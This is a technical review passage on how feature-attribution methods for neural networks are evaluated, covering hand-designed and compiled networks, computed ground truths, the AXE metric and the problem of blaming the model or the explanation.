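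Fisher and colleagues developed the range partly for models that outsiders cannot inspect. They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not its dominant factors. To reach this conclusion, they had to assume that their own class of models included a good model that relied on these features as much as COMPAS did. An experimenter who planted a cue has the trained network and can test it directly. The range is more useful to her before training, when she wants to know whether a model must use the cue to predict the data accurately.

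### A network that counts pixels

Zhang and colleagues, whose two-object experiment produced a network that ignored half of the planted features, avoid the problem by setting a network's weights by hand instead of training it. They designed the network to find the dominant colour in an image. Each image contains patches of several foreground colours on a background that is always the same dark grey. The network detects each foreground colour, counts its pixels and answers with the colour that has the most.

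The basic part recognises one whole number. It consists of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. First, Zhang and colleagues build a unit that checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

If x is at most i, both inner terms are zero. If x is larger, they differ by exactly 1. A number equals N if it is greater than N − 1 but not greater than N, so the detector for N is

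I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x)).

For N = 5, the steps are:

| x | Greater than 4? | Greater than 5? | I₅(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network adds the outputs of three number detectors and subtracts 2:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I₂₅₅(r) + I₁₂₇(g) + I₀(b) − 2).

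If all three numbers match, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If only two match, it is 0.

The counter then adds up the detector's outputs with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at each position. For a map of 6 by 6 pixels, one layer sums each block of 3 by 3, leaving four numbers, and the next layer sums those. All the weights are 1, which would be very unusual in a trained network, so Zhang and colleagues also made a version with irregular weights. In that version, several filters process each block, and their weights for each pixel still add up to 1 after the next layer combines them. One pixel might contribute 0.3 through one filter and 0.7 through another, while its neighbour contributes 0.9 and 0.1.

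This design has two properties that are rare in trained networks. *Sensitivity* means that adding or removing any ground-truth pixel changes the output. *Symmetry* means that each of these pixels changes it equally. Every orange pixel adds one to the orange count, so a correct map must mark all orange pixels equally. The network also converts the counts into probabilities that add up to 1, so pixels of other foreground colours lower the probability of orange, and the ground truth includes these negative contributions.

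### How the attribution methods did

Zhang and colleagues grade each map by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's total absolute score that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average absolute score of the relevant pixels, after scaling the map to run from −1 to 1. They combine the two into an F1 score and use 0.5 as the pass mark. A map that highlights only relevant pixels can still fail if its scores are uneven. For example, if there are 100 relevant pixels, and a map gives one of them a score of 1, the others 0.2 and everything else 0, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.21, so its F1 score is 0.34.

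| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | When the sign of the scores didn't count | On positive or negative contributions separately |
| LIME | With segments from the SAM or Quickshift algorithm | With segments from the Felzenszwalb algorithm |
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | With the true background colour as the baseline | With black as the baseline |
| GradCAM, ExPerturb and IBA | On positive contributions, against a blurred ground truth | Negative contributions not tested |

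DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colours. LIME scores whole segments of an image, so its result depended on how another program had divided it. At a pass mark of 0.6, LIME failed with the Quickshift segments too. The three methods in the last row produce smooth maps of positive evidence only, so Zhang and colleagues blurred the ground truth for them.

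The baseline is the value that stands for a missing pixel. Changing it from the background colour, (20, 20, 20), to black, (0, 0, 0), was enough to turn a pass into a fail. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. If the baseline is the background colour, every background pixel has a distance of zero and therefore a score of zero. With a black baseline, background pixels can receive nonzero scores. For natural photographs no one knows the right baseline, so the passes in the third row are hard to reproduce outside controlled experiments.

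Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check tests that change pixels and measure the effect on the output. They added channels that respond to any colour outside the design and connected them at random to the counter, to imitate a trained network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods with three such tests and calculated each ranking's correlation with the true one, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

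| Test | With erratic behaviour | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the highest-ranked pixels first | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion: remove the highest-ranked pixels first | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N: remove random sets of N pixels | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three tests matched the truth less closely when the network behaved erratically, and the insertion ranking was then almost unrelated to the truth. This is good evidence for the advice to restore a planted cue's original pixels instead of covering them. Unfamiliar inputs can't be the only problem, though, because the insertion test matched the truth only moderately well even when the network didn't behave erratically.

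### From a designed network to a trained one

Zhang and colleagues answer the objection that nobody uses networks like these by saying that their test can show a method is unfaithful but can't show it is faithful. They call a method faithful for a class of networks if its score reaches the pass mark on every network in the class. No one can check every network, but a single score below the mark disproves the claim that the method is faithful for that class. Developers usually present attribution methods as general tools, so one counterexample counts against a method.

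This reply works only if the designed network belongs to the class of networks the method is claimed to work on. If a developer claims only that a method works on trained image classifiers, a network with hand-set weights is not a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues recognised this as the main challenge and gave their network a conventional layout, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as the small standard network ResNet-8. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network.

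The colour detector shows how large the difference can be. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the actual pixel, here from (20, 20, 20) to (255, 127, 0). The detector's output stays at zero until the last 1/362 of the path, about 0.3%, where it rises to 1. If a tester approximates the path with 50 evenly spaced points, at most one falls in that stretch. A trained network would probably respond to a range of orange shades, and its output would rise more gradually. Integrated Gradients passed with the right baseline anyway, but a gradient method that failed on this network might still work on smoother ones.

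With a trained network, the ground truth is uncertain instead, because the experimenter has to infer the network's reliance on the cue from a limited number of changed inputs and may miss a fragment of the cue or a substitute for it. A designed network is best for finding errors in a method, such as DeepSHAP's confusion of signs, because its designer can trace every output to its cause. For a claim about how well a method works on trained networks, a trained network's measured reliance is less exact but more relevant evidence, because it comes from the kind of network the claim is about.

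### Compiled programs

Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, does for transformers what Zhang and colleagues did for other networks. It translates a short program, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The guarantee is exact because the compiler determines which part of the network carries out each step. But the weights are very regular, so the network again only weakly resembles a trained transformer.

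InterpBench is a 2024 collection of transformers trained to follow known programs. During training, its developers ran a network on two inputs and copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second. They penalised the network if its output did not change as expected from the program, or if components that should have no role affected the output. The weights look more natural because they come from ordinary training methods, but the guarantee is only approximate and depends on how closely the network matches the program under such swaps.

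Neither approach determines what an attribution method should report. For example, the program that computes the share of x's returns 2/3 for the text "x a x". Removing the "a" raises the share to 1, and removing either "x" lowers it to 1/2. Two testers who know exactly how the network works might still disagree about the correct scores. One might expect the "a" to get a negative score, while the other might say that only the x's matter because the program checks for them.

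### Computing the ground truth from a trained model

The 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keeps the trained model and computes a part's importance by removing that part and recording how the output changes. It starts from FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of artificial birds whose class depends on the combination of beak, wings, tail and other parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird resembles images the network was trained on.

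Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to three other kinds of data:

- **Silhouettes.** They turn each bird into a black-and-white shape. Some classes differed only in colour, so 47 of the original 50 remain.
- **Time series.** They trace the outline of the silhouette and record each point's distance from the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. To remove the wings, they delete them from the picture and trace it again from the same centre.
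- **Tables.** Each example has three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of their sines exceeds 0.6. An intervention lowers one feature by one step.

They then compared nine attribution methods with the computed importance, although not every method suited every kind of data. The main measure was the overlap between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the sets are identical.

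| Data | Highest overlap | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

The ranking for silhouettes depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap of the six methods but scored best on the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its success on one of these to its segments, which separate the bird from the background. LIME therefore does the easy part of the task, giving the background little importance, but doesn't identify which part of the bird matters.

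The plain gradient's near-perfect result on the tables is less impressive than it looks, because the definition of the ground truth favours this method. The ground truth is the change in the output after lowering a feature by 0.01, and measuring that is almost the same as measuring the gradient.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves a general version of this point. Occlusion scores each word in a text by how much the output changes when only that word is removed. The paper shows that occlusion always gets the best possible result on two common tests that also remove one word at a time. By the same reasoning, removing each bird part in turn would reproduce the framework's ground truth exactly. The 2026 results therefore show how closely nine other methods approximate occlusion. This comparison is useful if users want to know the effect of removing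 one part, but it has the same weakness as occlusion when features can replace each other.

Zhou and Shah go further and argue that if a test really measures the quality of an explanation, people should search directly for the explanation that does best on it. They did this with a classifier of film reviews, for two tests that remove or add words in order of importance. Their search scored 0.720 on the combined measure, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method. They also checked the result on other tests and found little sign that it merely exploited the measure they had optimised. Still, their approach depends on choosing the right test because, as they point out, someone can write a test on which any given attribution method comes first.

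### Evaluating without a ground truth

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating explanations without looking for correct scores. They argue that the standard for an explanation should depend on the particular input and model, but not on how the model treats artificial inputs unlike the real data. A ground truth taken from the data is the same for every model, so it fails the requirement that the standard depend on the model.

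Their alternative, AXE, asks how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's own output. It works on tables of data as follows:

1. For one example, take the n features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar examples in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the example from its outputs for these neighbours.
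4. Repeat for every example. The AXE score is the share of correct predictions.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate it with four clusters of points, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever the first number is positive. For the point (2, 2), choosing the first number as the explanation scores about 1, because points with a similar first number all get the same output. Choosing the second number scores about 0.5, because points with a similar second number come from two clusters with opposite outputs. A test that adds random noise to the chosen feature can miss this difference. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the first number from 2 to below zero only about once in 30,000 tries, so neither feature seems to matter.

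The strongest evidence for AXE comes from models built to fool LIME or SHAP. These models base their decisions about real people on a protected attribute such as race or sex, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanations attribute the decisions to an irrelevant feature. In all ten comparisons, the explanation that named the protected attribute scored higher on AXE. A test that perturbs the important features failed in three of the ten, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed in seven.

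AXE checks whether a feature predicts the model's output, but a planted cue and the object it accompanies can both predict the output even when only one influences it. For the network that uses only the sticker, suppose the sticker and the object are two columns in a table. If every cup has a red sticker, a cup's neighbours are other cups with red stickers, which get the same answer. An explanation that wrongly names the object therefore scores as well as the correct one. Zhou and colleagues' way of dividing credit has the same flaw, because it also compares only pictures from the dataset.

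Label reassignment would remove the tie. At r = 0.5, half of the cups have red stickers and half have blue ones, so the wrong explanation scores about 50% and the correct one close to 100%. At r = 0.8, the wrong explanation still scores about 80%. Reassignment also meets the third requirement of Rawal and colleagues, because the real data then includes cups with blue stickers.

### The model or the explanation

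When an attribution method does badly on a test, the method may be at fault, or the tester may be wrong about the model. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that almost every kind of evaluation has this problem. In tests that use synthetic data, the model may not have learned the intended features. In tests that retrain the model, the new model may not represent the old one. In tests that randomise the weights, the changed model may still make meaningful predictions. In tests where people predict the model's answers from an explanation, they may fail because they don't understand the task.

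In one of Akhavan Rahnama's examples, LIME assigns high importance to a bird's body in a photograph, but the network still classifies the picture as a bird when a tester blanks out the body. Akhavan Rahnama says the tester would wrongly blame LIME for the network's poor answer. That seems too generous to LIME, because an attribution method has to describe the network as it is, including its mistakes. If the answer really doesn't depend on the body, LIME's attribution is wrong. The better defence is that the blanked-out picture is unlike the pictures the network was trained on, or that the body and the rest of the picture are each enough for the answer.

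Measuring how much a network relies on a planted cue helps determine whether an attribution method is wrong about that cue. Suppose a method gives a watermark 2% of the importance. If the experimenter has only trained the network on watermarked scans, either the method or her assumption that the network uses the watermark could be wrong. If she has also restored the original pixels in 200 marked scans and the answer changed in 190 of them, the network depends on the watermark and the method has missed it. It is harder to tell whether a method that gives the watermark 60% is wrong, because the correct share depends on what else the network uses.

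Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take the ground truth from models simple enough to read, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With these models, a bad score means the explanation is wrong. But a method that works on logistic regression may not work on a neural network, and researchers don't agree on the ground truth even for logistic regression. Some use the weights, which are the same for every input, while others, including him, multiply each weight by the feature's value. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the values are 0.1 and 3, the first feature is more important by weight, but the second is more important by weight times value (−3 compared with 0.2).
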